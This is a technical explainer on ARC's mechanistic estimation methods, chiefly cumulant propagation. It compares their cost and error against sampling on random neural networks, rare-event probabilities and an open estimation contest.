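Given a tolerance ε, the estimator uses the smallest whole number K for which n^(−K) ≤ ε². Its running time therefore rises in steps as ε shrinks, while sampling's rises smoothly with the number of samples, 1/ε². The following table ignores constant factors and uses the factorized version from K = 3 onward.

| Samples needed (1/ε²) | K | Time of cumulant propagation | Time of sampling | Advantage over sampling |
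|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to n | 1 | n² | n² to n³ | 1 to n |
| n to n² | 2 | n³ | n³ to n⁴ | 1 to n |
| n² to n³ | 3 | n³ | n⁴ to n⁵ | n to n² |
| n³ to n⁴ | 4 | n⁴ | n⁵ to n⁶ | n to n² |

For any K of 3 or more, 1/ε² must be greater than n^(K−1), because otherwise a lower order would have been enough. Sampling therefore takes more than n² · n^(K−1) = n^(K+1), which gives the guaranteed factor of n over the factorized method's n^K. 1/ε² can be as large as n^K before the factorized method needs another order. At that limit, sampling takes n^(K+2), which is n² times as much as the factorized method.

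At width 1,000 and K = 3, the factorized method takes about 10⁹ operations, again ignoring constants, and meets any tolerance for which sampling needs between a million and a billion samples. Sampling takes 10¹² operations at the lower end of this range and 10¹⁵ at the upper end, so the factorized method's advantage grows from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a million. A tolerance slightly stricter than this range requires K = 4 and 10¹² operations, which reduces the advantage to a factor of a thousand again.

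The table also shows why Theorem 5.2 requires ε² = O(1/n²). When the tolerance corresponds to just over n samples, covariance propagation and sampling both take about n³ operations. When it corresponds to n² samples, covariance propagation is faster by a factor of n. The advantage is no smaller for K = 3, because the factorized third-order method also takes about n³ operations.

The basic version takes time n^(K+1), so its advantage over sampling ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of n, which it reaches at the best tolerance for each K. Theorem 5.1 therefore guarantees only that the basic version matches sampling. If nobody fixes a tolerance in advance, the best cases are the relevant ones. At order K, the factorized method reaches an error of about n^(−K) in time n^K, and sampling needs n² times as long to reach the same error.

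The "augmented" version, an option between successive orders, tracks some components of the higher-order cumulants that the basic version drops. This lowers the error by a constant factor. For K of 3 or more, the augmented version's running time has the same leading power of n as the basic version's.

### Constants, depth and narrow networks

The theorems do not give the width at which the advantage appears. At K = 3, the factorized method's running time scales as n³ and that of a forward pass as n², which suggests that at width 256 the method should use as much compute as 256 samples. But with four hidden layers, its FLOP count equals that of about 16,000 samples. Constants in the running time therefore account for a factor of about 60, and the error has further constants.

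Depth matters more. It has no effect on sampling's variance-normalized error, but for cumulant propagation, Wu and colleagues conjecture an error on this scale of at most

c_K (L/n)^K,

where c_K depends only on K. They base this on a heuristic analysis and have not proved it.

If the error is as large as this bound, we can work out how quickly depth reduces the advantage. Sampling needs about (n/L)^K runs to match the error, and each run takes Ln², for a total of n^(K+2)/L^(K−1). The factorized method takes L²n^K. Without the constants, its advantage is

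n²/L^(K+1).

At K = 3, doubling the depth makes the advantage 16 times smaller. By the formula, the advantage at width 256 falls to 1 at 16 hidden layers for K = 3 and at about 9 for K = 4. These depths are rough because the formula omits constants, but they show that higher orders are more sensitive to depth. At any fixed depth, a wide enough network restores the advantage.

If depth L grows in proportion to width n, L/n stays constant, so the conjectured bound no longer shrinks as the network gets larger. The Alignment Research Center lists this case as an open problem. Wu and colleagues believe that some method without sampling can keep error from growing with depth, but they have not found one.

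For a network of fixed width, K has to keep rising as ε goes to 0. At width 16, matching a million samples requires K = 5, and each further 16-fold increase in the number of samples raises the required K by 1. The constants in the theorems depend on K and may grow without limit, so the theorems don't cover this case. Sampling keeps improving at its usual rate, and it is unknown whether any mechanistic estimator can keep up.

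The proofs also rely on independent Gaussian weights, and Wu and colleagues leave other distributions as an open question. Random recurrent networks are a particularly difficult case because they use the same weights at every step. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center notes that this reuse makes it much easier for interesting structure to arise by chance, and suggests that an estimator for these networks could be major progress toward the general matching sampling principle.

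### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC has also studied random problems that do not involve deep networks. The earliest was to estimate the volume of an intersection of half-spaces, meaning the probability that a random point x satisfies v · x ≥ 0 for each of m random vectors v. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, the probability would be 2^(−m), but random vectors are only nearly perpendicular.

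The method processes the half-spaces one at a time. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x lies in half-space t and 0 otherwise, so the target is the average of the product h₁h₂…hₘ. The method starts with the constant 1, multiplies it by h₁, and replaces the result with the polynomial of degree at most d that fits it best in squared error. It then multiplies that polynomial by h₂, fits a new one, and continues through hₘ. The estimate is the exact average of the last polynomial.

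Two half-spaces are enough to show how this works. Suppose v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and v₁ · v₂ = 0.1. For simplicity, let x be Gaussian, which gives the same probability because only the direction of x matters. With d = 1, the best fit to h₁ is 0.5 + 0.399(v₁ · x). Multiplying by h₂ and averaging gives

0.25 + 0.399² × 0.1 ≈ 0.26592.

The exact probability is about 0.26594, while treating the half-spaces as independent gives 0.25.

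The degree d is the largest whole number with n^d ≤ 1/ε², where n is now the number of dimensions. A polynomial of degree d has on the order of n^d coefficients, so it fits within the budget. Dropping higher degrees adds little error because the remaining half-spaces point in random directions. There are about n^(d+1) independent components of degree d + 1, and by symmetry the product of the remaining half-spaces is equally likely to overlap with any of them. The mean squared overlap with any one component is therefore at most about 1/n^(d+1), which is less than ε² by the choice of d.

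Fitting each polynomial by ordinary linear regression would take time of order 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. The Alignment Research Center reduced the total time to order m(log 1/ε)²/ε² by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, compared with mn/ε² for sampling. With n = 1,000 dimensions and ε = 0.001, (log₂ 1/ε)² is about 100, so the mechanistic method would be about 10 times faster if the constant factors were equal. Under the same assumption, sampling would be faster only when 1/ε is larger than about 2^√n.

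In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC calls this kind of method a deduction–projection estimator. It alternates between doing one step of a calculation exactly and simplifying the result so that it doesn't grow too large. Cumulant propagation has the same form, although it combines the two parts in a single approximate step.

The approach also works for random k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula requires several clauses to hold at once, and each clause is an OR of k variables or their negations, such as (x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃). A random assignment has a 7/8 chance of satisfying a clause with three different variables, so treating 100 such clauses as independent gives an estimated probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, that all of them hold. To account for variables that appear in more than one clause, the estimator multiplies in the clauses one at a time, as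 it does with half-spaces. ARC has a second method for 3-CNF formulas, based on simulating random walks.

The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post also reported success with the permanents of random matrices whose entries are 1 or −1, a case that ARC's later post describes as trivial. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products, each with one entry from every row and column. Here every product is 1 or −1 and any two are uncorrelated, so always estimating the average product as 0 gives a mean squared error of 1/n!. For a 20 × 20 matrix, matching this error by sampling would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The result is correct, but it is little evidence of how powerful ARC's methods are.

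Permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones are harder, and ARC's method does worse than sampling on them. A permanent is a sum of products of matrix entries. Here no product is negative, so the products cannot cancel. They are also correlated, because if two products share s entries, the probability that both equal 1 is 2^s times what it would be if they were independent.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has released the derivations for all these problems as internal notes. The methods generally depend on the problem having a lot of symmetry, which small changes can remove. For example, the vectors defining the half-spaces might come from a Gaussian distribution that favors some directions. ARC believes it can handle this case if the mean's direction is the only special one. As of its 2025 post, it had no solution for a general Gaussian distribution, or for half-spaces chosen by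 a learning algorithm.

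## What the measurements on random networks found

The theorems cover polynomial activation functions in wide enough networks, but don't specify the width required. Wu and colleagues therefore measured the error of cumulant propagation on ReLU networks of ordinary sizes. Their method clearly beats sampling in wide, shallow networks but does worse than sampling in narrow or deep ones.

### The design and the plots

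The networks had widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The method is exact for networks with only one hidden layer, so those did not need testing. Wu and colleagues ran the basic, augmented, factorized and factorized augmented versions with K from 1 to 4. Some of these are identical, which leaves 11 distinct algorithms for each network size.

Each result is the squared error averaged over five random seeds and all output neurons, so at width 256 it averages over 1,280 neurons. The results at different depths come from the same networks, stopped after different numbers of layers, so they are not independent of each other. The true values came from 2³⁴ samples.

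Their main plots show FLOPs on the horizontal axis and variance-normalized MSE on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. If one forward pass takes c FLOPs, N samples take Nc FLOPs and score 1/N, so for sampling

MSE = c / FLOPs.

On logarithmic scales, the error of sampling plotted against compute is a straight line with a slope of −1, because ten times the compute gives a tenth of the error. Each version of cumulant propagation is a single point, since it uses a fixed amount of compute and has a fixed average error. Versions whose points fall below the line have a lower error than sampling with the same compute.

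The slope of −1 also means that a point's vertical distance from the line equals its horizontal distance. An algorithm that is "100 times better" than sampling therefore has 1% of sampling's error at the same compute, and sampling needs 100 times the compute to match it. For example, the factorized version of cumulant propagation with K = 3 and four hidden layers uses about as much compute as 16,000 samples at width 256, which give an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. To be 100 times better, cumulant propagation needs an error of 6 × 10⁻⁷, which sampling reaches only with 1.6 million samples.

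### Results at width 256

The advantage of the two factorized versions depends heavily on depth. The break-even counts in this table follow from the published leading terms of the FLOP counts.

| Hidden layers | Factorized versions compared with sampling | Break-even samples, factorized, K = 3 | Break-even samples, factorized, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times better | 8,400 | 1.6 million |
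| 4 | about 10 to 100 times better | 16,000 | 3.2 million |
| 8 | worse once K reaches 4 | 32,000 | 6.4 million |

On networks with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling at budgets ranging from about 10⁶ to more than 10¹³ FLOPs. At some of these budgets, the advantage is a factor of slightly more than 100.

These results fit the conjectured effect of depth. Ignoring constants, the factorized method's conjectured advantage is n²/L^(K+1), so going from two hidden layers to four should reduce it 16-fold for K = 3 and 32-fold for K = 4. The measured advantage fell by a factor of 10 to 100. With eight layers and K = 4, the formula gives an advantage of only 2, so a modest constant factor can make the method worse than sampling.

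Error in the reference values limits how large an advantage the experiment can detect. Their normalized error is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so even an exact method would appear to be off by that much. With two hidden layers, the factorized version that needs the most compute (augmented, K = 4) uses about as much as 26 million samples, so its measured advantage could not exceed about 650. The limit is higher for the versions that use less compute.

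ARC acknowledges that its methods "break down as the depth grows". The contest participant jamesrahenry tested much deeper networks than the paper did, and reports in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) that ARC's code with K = 2 had about 39 times the error of his sampling entry.

### Narrow networks and the rate of improvement

Cumulant propagation does poorly in narrow networks, especially deep ones. Raising K can even make the estimate worse in these networks. Wu and colleagues left several points off their plots because their normalized MSE was above 10. A single forward pass has a normalized MSE of 1, so these estimates had more than ten times the mean squared error of running the network once.

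The conjectured error bound, c_K(L/n)^K, may explain this. At width 256 with four hidden layers, L/n is 1/64, so each extra order should reduce the error substantially. At width 16 with 12 hidden layers, L/n is 3/4, so each extra order reduces (L/n)^K by only a quarter, and a modest increase in c_K would be enough to cancel that. The factorized versions also stop saving compute at a smaller depth in narrow networks. By the published formulas with K = 3, the factorized version uses more FLOPs than the basic one beyond about 8 hidden layers at width 16, compared with 27 at width 256.

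Wu and colleagues plotted the error against width n for networks with four hidden layers. At large widths, the error closely follows the 1/n^K rate that their theory predicts. Doubling the width should halve the error for K = 1 and reduce it 16-fold for K = 4. They drew each predicted line through the measurement at the largest width, so the plot tests only the rate and not the constant. The theorems do not cover ReLU, so this plot is the main evidence that ReLU networks follow the same rate.

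The same rate implies that more width would restore the advantage that depth removes. When the width doubles, the error of the factorized method with K = 4 falls 16-fold and its break-even sample count rises 4-fold, so its advantage over sampling should grow 4-fold. Wu and colleagues therefore expect the method to overtake sampling again at eight hidden layers if the networks are wide enough, but they did not test widths above 256.

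The evidence on depth is less precise. At width 256, the error grows roughly as the conjectured L^K when the depth L is large. For K = 3, this means that doubling the depth multiplies the error by about eight. The deepest network had 12 hidden layers, so the experiment covers only a few doublings.

### Removing the two corrections

Without its two corrections (the separate treatment of repeated neurons and the extra total for odd K), the method's error stops falling as width increases. Wu and colleagues found that this reduced version could no longer compete with sampling at width 256.

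Both corrections were removed together, but the results for the two lowest orders show the effect of each one separately. For K = 1, the extra total is the layer's total variance, and it is the only correction that matters. Without it, the method assumes that every weighted sum has a variance of 1. The true variance in the first hidden layer is about 2, so the method estimates the average ReLU output as 0.40 instead of 0.56.

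In a network with one hidden layer, we can calculate the damage exactly. Each of the n neurons has an error of about 0.165, and the next matrix adds these errors with random weights of variance 2/n. The resulting MSE is

n × (2/n) × 0.165² ≈ 0.055,

or about 0.04 on the normalized scale, which is as accurate as 25 samples. The width n cancels, so a wider network does not help.

For K = 2, only the treatment of repeated neurons matters. Without it, the method computes a neuron's variance from the first term of the series it uses for covariances. For a typical neuron in the first hidden layer, this gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, but the true variance of the ReLU output is about 0.68. The method underestimates the variance of every neuron in the layer in this way, so the next layer's variances are too small at any width.

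### GELU, tanh and evenly spread inputs

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison at width 256 with GELU and tanh, again with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and describe the results as qualitatively similar to those for ReLU. They chose tanh because its output is bounded between −1 and 1.

The tanh networks needed biases to make the problem nontrivial, and cumulant propagation simply adds each bias to the estimated mean. They also needed a different initialization, so Wu and colleagues used weights with variance 2.025/n and biases with variance 0.111. At this "critical" setting, small differences between two inputs neither grow nor shrink on average as they pass through the layers. The method does not depend on a special property of ReLU, though all these networks still have independent Gaussian weights.

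Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, a stronger form of sampling that replaces independent random inputs with points that fill the space more evenly. They used scrambled Sobol sequences, a standard choice, in which a random shuffle of the points' digits keeps the estimate unbiased while preserving the even spread. This reduced the error by a factor of about 1 to 10 compared with plain sampling, much less than cumulant propagation did in the shallower networks.

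In other settings, these sequences can do far better. According to *Coarse scrambling for Sobol' and Niederreiter sequences* (2025), the variance falls almost as fast as 1/N³ for sufficiently smooth functions, compared with 1/N for plain sampling. But in very high dimensions, scrambled sequences can do substantially worse than plain sampling. *An integrated quasi-Monte Carlo method for handling high dimensional problems with discontinuities* (2017) explains that even for a smooth function, the faster rate may not appear at moderate sample sizes if the function depends on many of its inputs at once.

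A random MLP is a hard case for quasi-Monte Carlo because ReLU has a kink at zero and on average none of the 256 inputs matters more than the others. The method's gains probably come mainly from the part of the output that is linear in the inputs, which evenly spread points average very accurately. In a network with one hidden layer, removing this part entirely would reduce the variance from about 1.36 to 0.36, a factor of about 4, which is within the measured range.

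### Squared error and rare events

For rare events, comparing squared error at matched compute can make a useless estimate look good, because always answering 0 has a lower expected squared error than drawing N samples when the probability is well below 1/N.

Relative error is the typical error divided by the true probability p. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, gives it as √((1 − p)/p) for a single sample, and averaging N samples divides this by √N. If p is 1/(100N), sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%. About 99% of the time it finds no examples and returns 0. The other 1% of the time it usually finds one and returns 1/N, which is 100 times too high. Always answering 0 has a relative error of 100% and needs no computation.

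An estimator can therefore beat sampling in this range without using any information about the network. It also has to be more accurate than a constant estimate of 0, by a large enough margin to be useful.

Another response is to replace squared error. Gabriel Wu (not Wilson Wu, the first author of the 2026 paper) and Jacob Hilton did this in the transformer experiments that Hilton's talk described. As Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a sample average that is almost always 0 cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

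p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose the true probability is one in a million. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Squared error ranks them the other way round, and makes the high estimate 100 times worse than the low one. For a safety test, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm, the Itakura–Saito ranking makes more sense.

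But this loss is infinite when the estimate is 0, and several of the methods often returned 0. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real application. They propose a family of losses that stay finite at 0 and have a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

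Which method did better depended on the choice of loss. Parulekar and Liu developed a method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, it can estimate a probability of one in a million as six successive steps, each with a probability of about 1/10. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, their method beat ARC's method of recombining parts of activations in models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it in a model with two. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, ARC's method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

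### The threshold experiment

Wu and colleagues kept squared error for their own test of rare events but largely avoided its problems in two ways. They sorted the events by probability so that the most common ones could not dominate the average, and they included an estimate of 0 as a baseline.

The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers. The last hidden layer used a threshold function instead of ReLU. Each neuron in that layer outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3.

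The probabilities vary widely because each neuron's sum has its own average. In a wide network, the sums entering the fourth hidden layer have a standard deviation of about 0.9 across inputs, while their averages are typically about 1.1 above or below zero. If we treat the sums as Gaussian, a sum with an average of 0 exceeds 3 about once in 2,700 inputs, and one with an average of −2 does so about once in 100 million. Wu and colleagues grouped the probabilities into seven ranges, each a factor of 10 wide, and used 205 random seeds in all.

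The factorized method with K = 3 used about as many FLOPs as N = 5,695 samples, which makes 1/N about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities 100 times lower than this, around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. It outperformed all the baselines down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N, or about two in 100 million. Below that, no method did significantly better than estimating 0.

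Sampling's relative error at that probability is about 1,000%, compared with 30% for the method. Its squared error is therefore more than 1,100 times as large, and it would need over six million runs to do as well. When the method estimates ordinary averages at this depth, its advantage over sampling is only a factor of 10 to 100. The method's squared error is only about 11 times smaller than that of always answering 0, but the result is still a success, because an error of 30% is small enough to distinguish one in a million from one in 100,000.

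Two other baselines help to explain where the accuracy comes from. Both use samples to measure the sums entering the threshold, and then extrapolate to values that the samples rarely or never reach:

- Gaussian extrapolation estimates each sum's mean and variance from samples, and calculates how often a Gaussian with that mean and variance would exceed 3.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from samples, and then applies the same formula for the threshold that cumulant propagation uses.

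For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, answering 0 and plain sampling. Gaussian extrapolation did about as well with means and variances from sampling as with those from cumulant propagation, so most of its error comes from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Cumulant extrapolation includes the third cumulant, but it was less accurate than cumulant propagation because sampling estimates that cumulant less accurately.

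Third cumulants matter so much here because a slight skew has a large effect far from the mean. A Gaussian exceeds its mean by more than 4.5 standard deviations with probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶. For a distribution scaled to variance 1 with a third cumulant of 0.02, the standard first correction raises this probability by about 30%, and raises the probability of exceeding six standard deviations by about 70%. Corrections from the fourth and higher cumulants grow even faster with distance from the mean, so an estimate that stops at K = 3 eventually fails.

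The 2026 baselines omit splitting and importance sampling, even though importance sampling is the strongest known competitor and did best in Wu and Hilton's transformer tests. Importance sampling should be easy to apply here, since the inputs are Gaussian and the program can compute the weights exactly. The result shows that cumulant propagation beats plain sampling and simple extrapolation at estimating rare events in random networks, but whether it beats the best sampling methods is still unknown.

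### Bias and variance

An estimator's mean squared error (MSE) is its squared bias plus its variance. The bias is how far its average answer is from the truth, and the variance measures how much its answer changes from one run to the next. For a particular network, the error of sampling is all variance. Cumulant propagation returns the same answer every time, so its error is all bias, and repeating it doesn't reduce it. If both methods have the same MSE for a single run, averaging 100 separate runs of sampling makes its root mean squared error ten times smaller than that of cumulant propagation.

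Whether an error is random or a consistent bias makes no difference for a single estimate, but it matters in training, where a program makes thousands of estimates and adds up their effects. Suppose each of 256 training steps contains an error of size 0.1. Independent random errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.1 × √256 = 1.6. If the errors all point in the same direction, they add up to 25.6, 16 times as much. The bias will change as the network changes, but each step changes the network only a little, so successive errors are likely to be similar.

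Wu and colleagues used a small distillation experiment to test cumulant propagation in training. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher was a random MLP with hidden layers of width 16, and the student had hidden layers of width 8. Both had four hidden layers, 16 inputs and 16 outputs. The loss was the expected squared difference between their outputs, averaged over the output neurons.

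To estimate this loss without samples, they treated the two networks as one. At each layer, they stacked the teacher's and student's activations into a single list and combined their weight matrices into a larger matrix, with zeros where one network would otherwise affect the other. Both halves received the same Gaussian input. For a teacher output A and the matching student output B, the loss then follows from means and covariances alone:

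E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Covariance propagation (K = 2) estimates every term on the right. The whole calculation is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change in each of the student's weights would change the estimated loss, and gradient descent uses this to reduce the loss. Wu and colleagues call this process mechanistic distillation.

Wu and colleagues compared mechanistic distillation with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss at each step from a batch of random inputs. A batch of 36 inputs used about as many FLOPs per step as covariance propagation. They ran both methods for 256 steps and tuned each learning rate to within a factor of 2, which gave 0.25 for stochastic gradient descent and 0.5 for mechanistic distillation.

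Both methods worked, but ordinary training did slightly better. The outputs had an average variance of 0.23, which is the loss of a student that learns only the teacher's average outputs. Both students had a lower loss, so they learned something about how the teacher responds to different inputs.

Wu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. One is bias, which can build up over the training steps, while the noise in ordinary training tends to cancel. Gradient descent may make the bias worse, because it reduces the estimated loss, and some changes may do that only by making the estimate too low. The other is that the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training starts. The experiment does not separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to measure the estimate's bias at different points in training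 and compare it with the bias on random networks of the same size.

The networks were also much narrower than those on which cumulant propagation does best. Wu and colleagues kept them small because a much wider teacher can make the student's learning problem difficult, and they chose K = 2 because it remains fairly accurate at widths as low as 8. A close result under these conditions provides little evidence about wider networks.

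Having no variance could help if the loss depends on a rare event. Over 256 steps with batches of 36, ordinary training uses 9,216 inputs. An event with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among them, and if it never appears, training does nothing to prevent it. A mechanistic estimate can include the event at every step, even if its estimated probability is somewhat wrong. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects networks trained with such estimates to generalize differently, even if the training is no more efficient overall. The distillation loss contained no rare event, so this possible advantage could not affect the result.

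## What an open contest at a fixed budget found

ARC's measurements stop at 12 hidden layers. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the contest that counts compute with flopscope, covers networks of up to 32 layers and allows any method, including sampling. In the deepest round, the best of the documented entries ran the network on tens of thousands of carefully chosen inputs, although ARC strongly expected, when it announced the contest, that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

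### The same number of forward passes in every round

The contest had a warm-up round, followed by two phases with prizes of $50,000 and $100,000. Its networks follow the setup of Wu and colleagues but omit the last matrix, so the target is the average ReLU output of each neuron in the last layer. A network with L layers has L weight matrices, and one forward pass therefore takes 2n²L FLOPs.

| Round | Width × layers | FLOPs per forward pass | Budget in FLOPs | Forward passes in the budget |
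|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 1.05 × 10⁶ | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 64,850 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 4.19 × 10⁶ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 64,850 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 3.36 × 10⁷ | 2⁴¹ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,536 |

AIcrowd quadrupled the budget when the network became four times deeper, and made it about eight times larger in Phase 2, when the number of weights grew eightfold. The budget therefore allows about 65,000 sampling runs in every round, while the compute an analytic method needs changes much more with the network's shape.

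### What plain sampling scores

According to AIcrowd, the score on each network is

score = MSE × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the compute that the entry used and B is the budget. The leaderboard ranks entries by their average score, and lower is better. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros and sets the multiplier to 1. In June, AIcrowd's contest page gave the lowest multiplier as 0.5, but the Phase 1 scores fit 0.1. For example, one entry had an MSE of 1.218 × 10⁻⁶, used 10.95% of the budget and scored 1.334 × 10⁻⁷, which is the product of the two.

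Plain sampling with N runs has an MSE of V/N, where V is the variance of a single run, and uses about N/65,000 of the budget. The product of the two is about V/65,000 for any N, so sampling scores the same with any share of the budget from one tenth upward. Below one tenth, the multiplier stops falling, so using fewer samples makes the score worse.

jamesrahenry's survey of the entries reports that a participant, qi_zhang5, measured V as about 0.0405 in the Phase 1 networks. Dividing this by 65,000 gives a predicted score of 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling. The observed score is 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, about 4% higher.

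V is small because a ReLU network's outputs for different inputs become more similar as the network gets deeper. Under He initialization, the mean square of a neuron's ReLU output is about 1 at every depth. With eight layers, the mean square of the true averages, which is also the MSE of always answering 0, is about 0.83, leaving a variance of about 0.17. With 32 layers, the variance is about 0.04.

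The lowest multiplier strongly affects methods that use very little compute. In AIcrowd's tests at 256 × 8, covariance propagation had an MSE of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ and used as many FLOPs as 385 forward passes. Averaging 385 runs would give an MSE of about 0.17/385 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, so covariance propagation's MSE is about 12 times lower at matched compute. But its contest score is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is worse than plain sampling's score of about 0.17/65,000 = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. It loses because it uses less than 1% of the budget and cannot use the rest to improve its accuracy.

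Contest scores therefore show which method makes the best use of somewhere between 6,500 and 65,000 forward passes, which is a different measure from ARC's comparison at matched compute.

### Provisional results

In the warm-up, the best entries appear to have combined variants of ARC's factorized third-order method with small trained networks that took the estimated cumulants as inputs. In Phase 1, AIcrowd found that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling.

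The Phase 1 scores below come from the public leaderboard and participants' write-ups as of August 2026. Most of the measurements in the write-ups come from the participants' own tests. Many of them are taken from a survey that jamesrahenry compiled with the help of a language model.

Prizes depend on a separate test. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner (2026) pointed out an entry that used exactly the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones, which suggests that it treated the public networks specially. The organizers replied that they would rank prize candidates only by re-running them on new networks. Each team could enter up to two submissions for this test, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026).

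The re-run for Phase 1 was still under way when Phase 2 opened on 18 August. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October, and one participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. However, by early December 2026 the organizers do not seem to have published an official ranking for either phase or the results report they had promised.

### Inputs spread evenly over a sphere

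skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes the approach behind most of the best documented entries. It starts from a symmetry of the problem. If we multiply the input of a ReLU network without bias terms by a positive number, the output is multiplied by the same number. A Gaussian input is a random length times an independent random direction, so

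expected output = average length × average output over all directions of length 1.

In 256 dimensions the average length is about 15.98. The remaining problem is to average the network's output over the surface of a sphere.

Nygaard's entry averages over 66,048 fixed directions, which are the same for every network. They come from 129 orthonormal bases, each consisting of 256 perpendicular directions, together with the opposite of every direction:

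129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048.

Any two directions from different bases have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16, so the bases are as evenly spread as possible. Mathematicians call them mutually unbiased bases (MUBs). They can be built from the Kerdock code, an error-correcting code. In 256 dimensions, there can be at most 129 of them.

The full set is a spherical 5-design, so the average of any polynomial of degree up to 5 over these directions exactly equals its average over the whole sphere. The set also includes the opposite of each direction, which cancels every term of odd degree. We can split the network's output, which is not itself a polynomial, into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every part except the constant one adds noise to the estimate when the inputs are random, but only the parts of even degree 6 and above cause errors with this set.

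On the 50 public networks, the entry had an MSE of 2.416 × 10⁻⁷, 2.7 times lower than plain sampling with the full budget. It used 64% of the budget and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

The difference between 2.7 and 4.2 comes from using fewer operations. Running the network normally on 66,048 inputs takes 2.77 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, slightly more than the budget. The Kerdock directions follow a regular pattern of signs, so a fast transform can compute the first layer in eight rounds of additions and subtractions. This reduces the total to 98.9% of the budget.

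For the later layers, nygaard multiplied matrices with a five-level Strassen-type method, which needs 7⁵ = 16,807 block products instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. In a test on 100 other networks, this reduced compute to 64% of the budget, improved the score by a factor of 1.54 and barely changed the error. Plain sampling could use the same multiplication method, so 2.7 is a fairer measure of what the evenly spread inputs contribute.

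Using fewer bases did not help. In nygaard's tests, reducing the number of bases from 129 to 64 halved the number of inputs but raised the MSE from 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁷. With independent samples, halving the number of inputs would only have doubled the MSE.

### How much better a fixed set could be

According to jamesrahenry, two participants proved results about the expected error of such sets over infinitely wide random networks. Ely2sh proved that, among sets made of orthonormal bases and their opposites, mutually unbiased bases have the lowest expected error at every depth. Kaileh57 proved more broadly that, for 32 layers, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions can be more than about 0.02% better than the complete Kerdock set, even with unequal weights, as long as none are negative.

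Measurements also favor the Kerdock set. Team Puffi compared several kinds of input on the same networks and found that independent Gaussian inputs gave 2.36 times the error of the Kerdock bases, while scrambled Sobol points with their opposites gave 1.39 times the error. Some entries left out the 129th basis, and participants disagree about how much it helps. Team Puffi found that adding it reduced the error by 19%, while ely2sh measured a reduction of about 0.9%. They used different networks and procedures, and nobody had reconciled the two results by August.

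Methods that handle low-degree polynomials exactly also have a limit, because ReLU's kinks create parts of very high degree. Another participant, trim_qewas, found that 10% to 16% of the output variance was in parts of degree 7 and above, and therefore estimated that these methods can improve on plain sampling by a factor of at most 7 to 9, however high the degree they handle exactly.

The even spread of Sobol points also removes most of the noise that a linear control variate would remove. This is another way of reducing variance, which subtracts from the output a simple function whose average is known. When Qi_zhang5 tested one, it reduced the variance by a factor of 1.42 with independent inputs but only 1.04 with Sobol points.

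### A win that is not mechanistic

The Kerdock entry uses only information from running the network, and it relies on the network behaving similarly in the directions it did not test. The entry is not mechanistic under ARC's rule, which forbids assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, say the same about quasi-Monte Carlo in general.

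This also causes a problem for ARC beyond the contest. ARC had hoped to find a formal property that could stand in for the undefined word "mechanistic", and its candidate was a finite "cumulative squared error". For plain sampling, the squared errors with 1, 2, 3 and more samples add up to σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always keep its total finite, which requires beating sampling by slightly more than a logarithmic factor. AI systems could then have searched for estimators with this property without having to judge whether they were mechanistic.

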